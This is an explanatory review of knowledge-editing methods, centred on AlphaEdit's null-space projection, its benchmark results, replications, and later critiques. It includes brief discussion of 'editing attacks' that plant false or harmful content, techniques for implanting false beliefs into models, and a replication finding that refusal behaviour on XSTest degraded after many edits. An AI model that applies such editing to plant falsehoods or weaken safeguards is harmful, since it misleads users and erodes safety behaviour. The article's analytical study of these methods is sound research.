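# Knowledge editing as a safety tool: the evidence on AlphaEdit and related work from Xiangnan He's group

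## How AlphaEdit works and what its proof guarantees

Knowledge editing techniques, also called model editing, change a language model's answer about a chosen fact without retraining the model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the preceding words. Its knowledge of the world is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of that knowledge is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date, for instance when a country elects a new president. Retraining a whole model takes far more computation than fixing one answer justifies. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, takes less computation but is still slow. One version, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on many generated documents that all assume the new claim is true. An editing method instead computes a small change to a few of the model's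 weight matrices and adds it to them.

Knowledge editing is appealing for safety because it could let a developer correct one dangerous falsehood, or remove one harmful piece of knowledge, without affecting the rest of the model. An edit must change what the model actually does and leave everything else unchanged. AlphaEdit comes with a mathematical proof about the second requirement.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced the method in *AlphaEdit* (2024). Junfeng Fang and Houcheng Jiang are joint first authors, and Xiang Wang and Xiangnan He are the corresponding authors. All four work at the University of Science and Technology of China, and Fang also works at the National University of Singapore. *AlphaEdit* was published at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, where it was selected for an oral presentation.

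The paper discusses safety in two places. In the ethics statement, its eight authors concede that directly changing stored knowledge could introduce false or harmful information, and they urge "strict validation and oversight". Researchers now call deliberately planting such content an editing attack. In discussing future work, they suggest that their projection technique could improve particular model abilities, including safety, without degrading others. Both statements come from all eight authors, not He in particular. The second is a suggestion for later research, since the paper's experiments concern factual edits and general language tasks.

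### A weight matrix as a store of facts

Current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. Every feed-forward layer ends in a weight matrix, W. Researchers often interpret W as a lookup table that takes in a vector k, the key, and returns a vector v = Wk, the value. For the fact "Acolman Municipality is located in the country of Mexico", the key encodes the subject ("Acolman Municipality") and the relation ("is located in the country of"), and the value encodes the object ("Mexico"). To make the model answer "Poland" instead, an editor first searches for a new value that makes "Poland" the likely next word, then changes W so that the old key produces the new value.

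AlphaEdit modifies the locate-then-edit approach, which Kevin Meng and colleagues established with ROME in 2022. They located the relevant weights by causal tracing, which adds random noise to the model's internal states, restores those states piece by piece, and checks which restorations bring back the right answer. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered most, so ROME rewrites a fact by changing weights there. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts.

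MEMIT chooses its change Δ by least squares. Stack the keys and wanted values of the new facts into matrices K₁ and V₁, and the keys and values of the preserved knowledge into K₀ and V₀. Then, leaving out a weighting factor, minimise

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the damage to the old ones, so any solution is a compromise. Fang and colleagues argue that existing methods favour the new facts, and that the damage accumulates in sequential editing, where one batch of edits follows another on the same model. In one example, they used MEMIT to make a long run of edits to a model, including one that placed Lower Assam in Romania. When asked for directions to Lower Assam, the model produced little but the word "Romania", repeated many times.

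### The derivation

AlphaEdit takes the second term out of the compromise and turns it into a constraint.

Nobody can list everything a model knows, so Fang and colleagues follow MEMIT and estimate K₀ from about 100,000 triples drawn at random from Wikipedia. Each triple contributes one column to K₀. The number of rows, d₀, is the width of the layer and is much smaller than 100,000. The aim is a change that has no effect on any of these columns. The directions that allow this make up the null space of K₀ (strictly, its left null space, which is all vectors x with xᵀK₀ = 0).

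K₀ has 100,000 columns, which makes it awkward to handle, so AlphaEdit uses K₀K₀ᵀ, which is only d₀ × d₀ and has the same left null space. If xᵀK₀ = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, multiplying on the right by x gives ‖xᵀK₀‖² = 0, so xᵀK₀ = 0.

Next they decompose K₀K₀ᵀ into UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue that goes with each one, listed in Λ, measures how far the preserved keys extend along it. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that no preserved key uses. Collect those columns in a smaller matrix Û and set P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P strips away everything except its null-space part, so PK₀ = 0. Replace the change Δ by ΔP, and

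(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀ = V₀.

That line is the whole guarantee. Whatever Δ may be, the edited matrix gives exactly the old value for every key in K₀.

With the preserved facts out of the way, the remaining problem is to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

The first term installs the new facts. The second, the regularization term, keeps the change small and the calculation stable. The third protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of Kₚ; W already gives the right values for them, so it is enough to keep the change in their outputs small. Earlier edits therefore get a penalty, and the proof covers only the original sample. Write R = V₁ − WK₁ for the gap between wanted and current values, set the derivative to zero, and the answer comes out in closed form:

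ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

The corresponding MEMIT update is R K₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹. The projection adds almost no computation, since P does not depend on the new facts and a developer can compute it once. A batch of 100 edits to LLaMA3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, took about 223 seconds with either AlphaEdit or MEMIT.

### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. The matrix W = [2, 0] has a single row, so each value is just a number. The only preserved key is (1, 0), with output 2. The new key is (0.6, 0.8). Its current output is 1.2 and its target output is 3, a gap of 1.8. The example omits the regularization term so that the edit can hit its target exactly.

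The smallest unconstrained change that closes the gap is 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = [1.08, 1.44]. The edited matrix is [3.08, 1.44]. The new key now gives 3, but the preserved key gives 3.08 instead of 2.

The preserved key is zero in the second coordinate, so AlphaEdit's projection P keeps that coordinate and deletes the first, which reduces the new key to (0, 0.8). The change has to close the whole gap of 1.8 through the second coordinate, so it is [0, 1.8/0.8] = [0, 2.25], and the edited matrix is [2, 2.25]. The new key now gives 1.2 + 1.8 = 3, and the preserved key still gives 2.

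A third key, (0.8, 0.6), belongs to a fact that was not in the sample. AlphaEdit changes its output from 1.6 to 2.95, a shift of 1.35. The unconstrained edit would have shifted it by 1.73, so the projection helps a little here. For the key (0, 1) the projection does harm, increasing the shift from 1.44 to 2.25, because keeping the change out of the protected directions pushes more of it into the others. The proof covers only the sampled keys and exact linear combinations of them.

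### Facts outside the sample

Researchers use standard measures to test how much this matters. Efficacy is how often the edited model favours the new answer on the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is how often it does so on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity is how often its answers about neighbouring facts remain correct. For example, after an edit that places Acolman Municipality in Poland, the model should still place Guadalajara in Mexico.

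On CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits like this one, Fang and colleagues count an edit as effective if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if a third answer beats both. On ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, the new answer must be the model's first choice. Later papers often apply this stricter rule to CounterFact too, which changes the scores substantially. An unedited LLaMA3 has a specificity of about 89 under the looser rule and about 22 under the stricter one. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines them.

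Fang and colleagues also tested the effect of sample size by recomputing K₀ from smaller and smaller portions of the Wikipedia data and making the same edits each time. On LLaMA3 and CounterFact, cutting the sample to a tenth of its size lowered efficacy only from 98.90 to 95.21, but specificity fell from 67.88 to 56.12. So the protection does come from the sample, and a smaller sample protects less. Even with the full sample, specificity was more than 20 points below the unedited model's 89.48, as one would expect if the sample does not cover the keys of many neighbouring facts.

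The proof also applies to only one matrix, while AlphaEdit edits several layers. Fang and colleagues change layers 4 to 8 in LLaMA3, and layers 3 to 8 and 13 to 17 in the older models GPT-J and GPT2-XL, respectively. The key that enters layer 5 depends on the output of layer 4. For a sampled fact, layer 4 gives the same output as before at the position of the sampled key, but attention also brings in information from the other words of the prompt, and their outputs may have changed. The key at layer 5 can then differ from the one in K₀, in which case the projection for layer 5 protects a key that the model no longer produces. The proof does not cover this case. Fang and colleagues compared the model's internal states on 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits and found that AlphaEdit barely changed their overall distribution. This is good evidence against a general collapse, but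 only indirect evidence that individual facts are preserved, because their internal states can change a lot while the overall distribution stays stable.

### An approximate null space

The derivation keeps the directions whose eigenvalue is zero, but real models have hardly any. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero.

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, meaning that every eigenvalue is positive. This is expected with 100,000 keys in a space of far fewer dimensions. The true null space then contains only the zero vector, so P is zero and no edit is possible. In such a model, the theorem holds exactly only for a method that makes no edits. The cutoff allows AlphaEdit to edit, but it also means that PK₀ is no longer exactly zero.

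A weaker guarantee still holds. If D is the sum of all projected changes made so far, the squared drift in the preserved outputs, summed over the sample, is at most 0.01 × ‖D‖², because every direction in use has an eigenvalue of at most 0.01. (If an implementation averages K₀K₀ᵀ over the keys, the bound applies to the average squared drift per key.) A modest total change therefore causes modest drift, but the bound grows with the size of D, which tends to increase with every batch.

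Bingqing Liu and colleagues measured the drift, which they call knowledge leakage, over 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3. Under AlphaEdit it kept growing, even though the method's main claimed advantage is that it preserves K₀. It was also often larger than under MEMIT, which has no null-space constraint and only penalises damage.

They also suggest why protecting earlier edits, as the Kₚ term does, helps preserve the model's general abilities. They prove that if successive changes do not cancel one another out, accounting for earlier keys keeps the total change smaller, because new updates overlap less with old ones. Their method, BetaEdit, builds on this by putting the penalty on damage to K₀ back into the objective, alongside the projection, and by recomputing P about every 1,000 edits to cover past edits as well as the Wikipedia sample.

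In their tests, which made CounterFact edits one at a time and used the strict scoring rule, AlphaEdit's efficacy on LLaMA3 had fallen to zero by 5,000 edits. BetaEdit still scored 89.0, and a version of MEMIT that also protected earlier edits scored 87.1. On GPT-J, however, AlphaEdit scored 95.9 at the same point, about as well as BetaEdit. Leakage can therefore ruin one model and leave another usable, and the proof gives no way to predict which will happen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that BetaEdit struggles when several edits concern the same subject, such as corrections to one person's biography.

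### New facts that resemble preserved ones

The constraint that protects old knowledge can also prevent the new fact from being stored. In the worked example, the projection left 0.8 of the new key's length. If the key had been almost parallel to the preserved one, almost nothing would have remained, and the weight change would have had to be enormous. If the fact to be edited had been in the sample, an exact projection would have made the edit impossible.

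Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEdit+*, work this out with the regularization term included. Let λ be the weight on that term and take a single new key k₁ of length 1. After the edit, the share of the original gap that remains is

λ / (λ + ‖Pk₁‖²).

‖Pk₁‖² is roughly 1 − s², where s is the cosine similarity between the new key and the closest preserved key. The table applies the formula with λ = 0.1, the suggested value for one edit. The middle column gives the size of the change needed to close the gap completely without regularization, as a multiple of the gap.

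| Similarity s | Size of an exact edit | Gap left when λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 83% |
| 1 | impossible | 100% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because a key can be a mixture of many preserved keys without being very similar to any one of them. In that case, even less of the key survives the projection than s suggests.

Similar algebra shows how an earlier edit can interfere with a new one. With λ at 0.2, 17% of the gap remains if the old and new keys are unrelated, and 55% if they are the same. Within a batch, an edit whose wanted value is very far from the current one can also raise the error of other edits whose projected keys overlap with its own.

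To check the theory, Qing Liu and colleagues built test sets around these difficulties. For one set, they rephrased facts from the preserved Wikipedia sample and changed the answers, for example moving the Indian village of Bahrawal from Bhopal district to Indore district. AlphaEdit's overall score dropped by about 12% on average between the least and the most conflicting cases. The drop was about 11% for clashes with earlier edits and about 6% for distant target values. These losses are well short of the total failure in the last row of the table, presumably because the approximate null space leaves some room for edits even when keys are close to the sample.

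AlphaEdit+ addresses each problem. It weakens the protection of earlier edits in proportion to their conflict with the new ones. For the hardest fifth of the edits, it starts with a target halfway between the old value and the new one, then moves towards the new one in steps. It also loosens the projection by adding back the directions with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues, one at a time, as long as the overall objective improves. On the set of altered Wikipedia facts, these changes raised efficacy from 87.75 to 95.55 on LLaMA3 and from 78.67 to 98.69 on GPT2-XL, with no loss of specificity. Editing took longer, however, with the time more than doubling on the slowest of the new test sets.

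This last remedy is the opposite of BetaEdit's, which adds protection because preserved outputs drift too much. AlphaEdit+ removes some protection because difficult edits otherwise fail. Every direction it adds back is one that the preserved keys use, so choosing how many to allow again means balancing new facts against old ones, a compromise AlphaEdit was meant to eliminate.

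## Benchmark results and their replication

The proof covers only a sample of facts, and only approximately, so AlphaEdit has to be judged by how edited models score in tests. In their main experiment, Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 randomly chosen facts from a benchmark into a model, in 20 successive batches of 100. They tested LLaMA3, GPT-J and GPT2-XL this way, each on CounterFact and ZsRE separately.

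Because CounterFact's new answers are false, an unedited model rarely prefers them, and a high score afterwards has to come from the edit. Each ZsRE question comes with a paraphrase and a control question that the edit should not affect. These are the CounterFact scores for two of the models:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | unedited | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
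| LLaMA3 | MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| LLaMA3 | AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J | unedited | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |

CounterFact scoring compares two answers, so a model that retained none of the facts would score about 50 in every column. MEMIT left LLaMA3 close to that state, which is why AlphaEdit's lead on that model looks so large. On GPT-J, MEMIT already scored 98.55 on efficacy, so AlphaEdit could gain only about one point. AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT on specificity on both models.

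After editing, LLaMA3 no longer correctly answered about one in five of CounterFact's prompts on neighbouring facts, despite AlphaEdit's proof. On ZsRE, specificity barely changed (31.89 before editing, 32.55 after), so the damage seems to depend on how close the control question is to the edited fact.

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 36.7%. The abstract describes this as the average gain for most locate-then-edit methods from adding AlphaEdit's projection, while the introduction calls it a gain over the best baselines. The abstract's description fits the detailed results better. Adding the projection to MEMIT and to PRUNE and RECT, two methods that trim an edit after computing it, raised editing scores by 28.24% on average and general-ability scores by 42.65%. Against the best baseline, the average gain was only 12.54% in efficacy and 16.78% in generalization. The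 paper's 32.85-point efficacy gain for LLaMA3 is measured against RECT's score of 66.05. Ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than RECT, at 83.33, but with much worse fluency and specificity.

Fang and colleagues also tested the edited models on six general language tasks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With AlphaEdit, LLaMA3 kept its original scores through 3,000 edits, whereas with the competing methods its scores were close to zero after 2,000.

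### An independent replication

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the released code, fixing only its software dependencies. On LLaMA3 and CounterFact they measured an efficacy of 99.25, a generalization of 93.40 and a specificity of 68.96, all within about a point of the published values. Results for the other two models matched just as well, and no ZsRE score differed from the published value by much more than two points.

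The replication did not reproduce the published results for generated text, which CounterFact scores on fluency and consistency. Fluency drops when a model repeats itself, and consistency compares the text with reference passages about the new answer. After editing, LLaMA3's consistency was 3.44, compared with the published 32.40, and its output was incoherent.

Some of this is probably due to a fault in the code, because the unedited model also scored only 3.55, against a published 24.14. Suresh and Hariharan traced a likely cause to the text-generation function, which can misalign the model's stored calculations when it processes prompts of different lengths together. They replaced it with a standard function and ran the prompts one at a time. The unedited model's scores then moved towards the published ones, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. They could not determine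 whether another bug or the editing itself was responsible. Until the cause is known, a model with an efficacy score of 99 may still be unable to write coherently about its new fact.

### Newer models

The replication also tested AlphaEdit on five models that the original paper had not covered. Results were best on Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.80 and a specificity of 79.97, only four points below the unedited model's specificity. Efficacy was 91.70 and 97.45 on two small Llama 3.2 models, but only 45.25 on Gemma2-2B and 48.85 on Phi3-3.8B.

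The suspected cause on Gemma2 is an extra normalization step. AlphaEdit assumes that what it adds to a feed-forward layer's output passes unchanged into the rest of the network, but Gemma2 rescales that output first. Suresh and Hariharan had also found that Gemma2's tokenizer was making the scoring code read the wrong position. They fixed this, but editing still reduced accuracy on ZsRE from 10.85 to 0.43.

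For Phi3, they suspect the fused weight matrices, which combine projections that Llama-style models keep separate and might cause errors in the step that locates a fact. This is a weaker explanation, since the matrix that AlphaEdit edits is still separate in Phi3. The unedited model also scored near chance, at 46.35. Given the words "The capital of France is", it rated Berlin slightly more likely than Paris. The CounterFact result for Phi3 is little evidence about AlphaEdit, because the test could not detect what the model knew even before editing.

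AlphaEdit showed a different weakness on Qwen3, a later model family. In *Moir* (2026), it left OLMo2 and Llama3 stable but reduced Qwen3's scores on maths and coding tests to nearly zero when used with the usual Wikipedia-based sample of preserved knowledge. With another sample, the scores stayed near their original level. Wikipedia contains little worked arithmetic or code, so the sample plausibly left the directions those skills use unprotected.

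### Beyond 3,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan also continued to 10,000 edits, still in batches of 100. Efficacy on CounterFact went as follows:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models performed at about chance level, and specificity was also near 50. The recoveries are unexplained, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

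The apparent failures midway through the run seem more likely to be an artefact. The reported margins of error imply that the final score covers all 10,000 edits. If so, at least 95% of the first 5,000 edits were working at the end, although about half had apparently failed midway and AlphaEdit has no mechanism for restoring old facts. GPT-J's general abilities also declined only gradually over the same run, and the model held up at 5,000 edits in the BetaEdit experiments.

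The evidence of collapse on LLaMA3 is much firmer, because the BetaEdit tests also found it. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) used a similarity measure to track the dominant directions of LLaMA3's edited weights over 10,000 edits. By the end, the highest similarity was below 0.3 and the model's general abilities had collapsed.

In the replication, LLaMA3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Suresh and Hariharan also tested safety with XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests that a model should refuse with harmless requests that only sound dangerous. LLaMA3-8B's XSTest score held steady until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of the weaker models.

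This drop is the most direct safety result in the replication, but it is hard to interpret because the model was also losing its reading comprehension and general knowledge. The drop may be part of a general breakdown, and it is not evidence that AlphaEdit weakens refusals in a model that otherwise still works.

### Why long runs fail, and a possible repair

The number of separate weight updates matters as well as the number of facts edited. Fang and colleagues made their 2,000 edits in only 20 updates. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits one at a time. Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on LLaMA3 after about 2,000 edits, but making all 10,000 in a single batch still worked.

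Their explanation is that the weights grow too much. Each method computes its change by dividing, in effect, by a matrix that sums over the keys it has to protect:

- MEMIT in its original form leaves past edits out of the sum. The divisor stays the same size, so every edit can add an equally large change, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of edits.
- AlphaEdit includes past edits, so the divisor grows. The hundredth change is at most roughly a hundredth of the size, and the total grows like a logarithm.
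- A single batch of n edits adds n contributions and divides them by a sum that also grows with n, so the total stays bounded.

These worst-case limits assume that keys and the gaps between old and new values stay bounded in size, which stops being true as a model nears collapse.

The repair is an update that handles edits one at a time but gives the same matrix as a single batch:

W_new = W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹.

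Here k is the new key, v is its target value computed on the *original* model, λ is the weight on new facts, and A sums over the preserved keys and every edit so far, including this one. The update corrects only the difference between the target and the current matrix's output for k. The equivalence is exact for one edited layer, or for several layers with independent objectives. It can fail when a change in one layer alters the next layer's keys.

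Liu and colleagues also derived a version for AlphaEdit, but their most detailed results are for the MEMIT version on Qwen3-8B. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the model still gave the new answer first on 91.3% of prompts, and its MMLU score was 70.5, down from 72.5 after the first 1,000. These results largely address the concern about collapse, but concerns about quality remain because only 49.0% of paraphrases produced the new answer, and specificity under this strict rule was 8.8. The general tests also did not include code writing or extended calculation, the skills that AlphaEdit destroyed in Qwen3 in *Moir*.

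### When the model has to write the answer

CounterFact compares two answers without having the model write anything. Many other editing tests use teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks whether it would have predicted each next word. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own words instead, so one early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer.

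*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The edited model begins with "Beyoncé", but under teacher forcing the tester supplies the correct words regardless of what the model predicts. The model then predicts several of the later words correctly and scores three out of five. When it generates the answer without this help, it names Beyoncé as the writer and scores zero. Teacher forcing also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything false that the model would have added.

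Yang and colleagues took questions from three established question-answering datasets and edited models on the ones each model had answered incorrectly. The edited models then answered freely, and another language model judged their answers. On Llama-2-7B-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5% success, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work.

In tests on Llama-3-8B, a model edited with MEMIT answered correctly 70.4% of the time when the testers cut its answers to the correct length, but only 52.9% of the time when it generated text until it stopped on its own. For example, one edited model correctly began its answer to a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". After 1,000 sequential edits, average success across the methods was about 10%.

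None of these figures are for AlphaEdit. The six methods tested were ROME and MEMIT (both locate-then-edit), a version of fine-tuning, a method that trains a second network to produce edits, and two that store edits in added components. The study shows that a method in this field can score high and still perform poorly, but it doesn't show how well AlphaEdit performs.

Ren, Song and colleagues tested AlphaEdit in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They let models write their own answers and had a large language model judge them. The judge agreed with human raters on 96% of 250 sampled cases. The table gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after sequential edits covering their whole ZsRE dataset. Portability is their measure of whether the model can use a new fact in related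 questions, such as ones that reverse the relation.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.70 | 2.40 | 14.26 | 3.68 |
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.38 | 8.56 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 84.40 | 75.56 | 16.03 | 46.41 |

AlphaEdit was by far the best of the methods that change the model's own weights, most of which had collapsed completely. Its efficacy was still about 25 points below the 94.47 that Fang and colleagues reported for ZsRE on a slightly different model. The unedited model scored only 14.26 for specificity on the same questions, so AlphaEdit's score of 8.38 was a loss of about six points.

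Results varied widely with the setting. On a second set of counterfactual edits, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 30.51 and its specificity fell from 30.19 to 1.33. Efficacy was 46 on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Ren and colleagues could not get the method to work at all on Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B.

SCR, the retrieval method that outperformed AlphaEdit, stores new facts as text outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. This slows each answer. It also leaves the old knowledge in the weights, so SCR can't replace editing when the aim is to remove knowledge.

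Ren and colleagues conclude that editing weights consistently damages a model's core abilities. They argue that some directions in a model's internal states normally carry very little signal, so even a small edit can overwhelm them. For MEMIT, larger distortions of this kind correlated strongly with lower efficacy (rank correlation −0.96). For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero, so their theory does not explain its failures. AlphaEdit was also an exception to their general conclusion in the maths tests. The reasoning model kept nearly all its accuracy after 100 edits with AlphaEdit, but almost none after 100 with ROME or RECT.

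AlphaEdit also performs poorly on long answers. In *DynEdit*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) edited free-form passages into Llama-3-8B and measured how much its output overlapped with the intended text, on a scale from 0 to 100. AlphaEdit scored 21.43, barely above the unedited model's 20.09. It sets the new value at a single position in the prompt, which is evidently not enough to encode a whole passage. AnyEdit, a later method from a team that again included Fang, Jiang and He, edits a passage in successive chunks and scored 77.91. Fu and Bai's own method, which concentrates on the words that are hardest for the model to predict, scored 91.6, or 80.3 when the question was paraphrased.

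## Whether an edited model uses the new fact

An edited model can give the new answer to one question and behave as before everywhere else, which is not enough for most safety purposes. If a developer corrects a wrong drug dose, the model has to use the right dose both when it plans a treatment and when someone asks for the dose.

### Ripple effects

When one fact changes, others usually should too. If Acolman Municipality were in Poland, its residents would pay in złoty and the capital of their country would be Warsaw. Roi Cohen and colleagues studied these further changes, called ripple effects, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Also in 2023, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues released MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions. To answer one, a model has to combine the edited fact with something it already knows, as in "What is the capital of the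 country where Acolman Municipality is located?"

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on MQuAKE in an appendix. It beat the other two methods tested, but every score was very low. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored 5.03, compared with 3.35 for MEMIT and 3.77 for RECT. Letting the model reason step by step raised AlphaEdit's score to 9.14. The GPT2-XL results were almost the same. Both models are old and may be bad at multi-hop questions on any subject, so the edits probably don't explain all of the failure.

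The same appendix has a better result for LLaMA3. On a set of recent facts, AlphaEdit's edits succeeded 96.10% of the time, and the model scored 57.30 on portability (using a new fact in related questions). Fang and colleagues had filtered out facts that produced unusually large internal vectors, because making those edits could destabilise the model. Ren and colleagues let models write their own answers and measured a portability score of only 8.56.

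### Negated prompts

A model that fails a multi-hop question may have stored the new fact but reasoned badly. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests that require almost no reasoning. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and complete the same prompt ending in "is not" with anything else.

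They tested nine locate-then-edit methods on four datasets, using the same procedure as AlphaEdit's main experiment. They also tried the reverse, editing in the claim that her mother language is *not* English and then giving the model the ordinary prompt. The table shows AlphaEdit's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns of figures show how often the model produced the exact edited answer. The last shows how often it accepted the new fact as true in a test described below.

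| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | Negated prompt | Ordinary prompt after a negated edit | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 | 33.5 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 | 65.8 |

Wei Liu and colleagues explain the failures with a shortcut hypothesis. They compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which a little meaningless noise makes the classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both methods search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and that change doesn't have to work through the meaning of the input. An edit may therefore only associate "Darrieux" with "English", whatever the rest of the sentence says. The old knowledge could also remain alongside this association, which would fit the finding of Xie, Cao and colleagues, in *Revealing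 the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, that edited models with near-perfect scores are still prone to giving the old answer.

The way these methods choose a key makes the hypothesis plausible. They take the key from the model's internal state at the last word of the subject, here "Darrieux". These language models process text left to right, so the state at "Darrieux" is identical whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edited matrix therefore produces the new value in both cases, and only later steps of the computation can take the "not" into account.

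The Wiki-Counterfact results show that edited models sometimes avoid giving the edited answer when a prompt is negated. AlphaEdit's model gave it on only 4.2% of negated prompts, and none of the other eight methods exceeded 8.2% on Llama. This contradicts the paper's statement that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. The paper also describes error rates on Wiki-Counterfact as usually higher than on the other datasets, but its own figures for negated prompts are far lower there. These low rates depend partly on the scoring rule. Under the looser rule, AlphaEdit's model favoured the edited answer over the old one on 78.2% of these prompts, so the edit may still push the model towards the wrong answer without making it the first choice.

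More seriously, the study reports no negation results for unedited models. An unedited model that gives Darrieux's language as French could reasonably complete "is not" with "English". Language models may also handle negation badly in general. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the 73.1% on CounterFact comes from editing.

The reversed edits are stronger evidence. After an edit asserting that the answer was *not* English, the model said "English" in 83.0% of such cases. The edit must have caused most of that, because an unedited model rarely gives CounterFact's false answers to ordinary prompts. But an editing method trains the model to produce a target word after a given prompt, and here that word was "English". The result shows that the procedure does not use the meaning of the sentence it is given, which matters most to a developer who wants to teach a model that something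 is false.

In the other test, the edited model judges whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact was 86.0, but the model judged only 31.2% of the new facts true. On Llama the drop was much smaller, from 95.6 to 76.5, and on Wiki-Counterfact there was no drop. With Llama, AlphaEdit had the highest true/false score of the nine methods on three of the four datasets.

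This test uses the unedited model only to select questions. Wei Liu and colleagues dropped items that the model had not answered with "true" or "false" before editing, and items it called true both before and after. This prevents a method from getting credit for facts the model already accepted. However, every statement in the test asserts the new fact, so a model would also score well if editing had made it more likely to call any statement true. Asking about the old fact as well, such as whether Darrieux's mother tongue is French, would have detected this.

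Together, the results are good evidence that an edit can change a model's answer without changing its judgement of the fact. They are weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that the whole approach is unsound, because the gap varies so much between models and datasets.

### Implanting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a higher standard. Their study, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, asks whether a model treats an implanted fact like one it learned in its original training. They call this belief depth and measure it by three criteria:

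- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that involve it only indirectly.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when it is told to scrutinise its knowledge, or when someone argues against it.
- Internal representations: the model's internal states for the implanted claim resemble its states for true statements.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Each came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. One reason for the detail is that ripple effects are often underspecified. For example, a one-sentence edit about gravity wouldn't settle whether a year on Earth would have a different length or some other mechanism would keep it the same.

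One of the obvious falsehoods is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules about temperature for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. They used another language model to judge whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and left out ambiguous responses.

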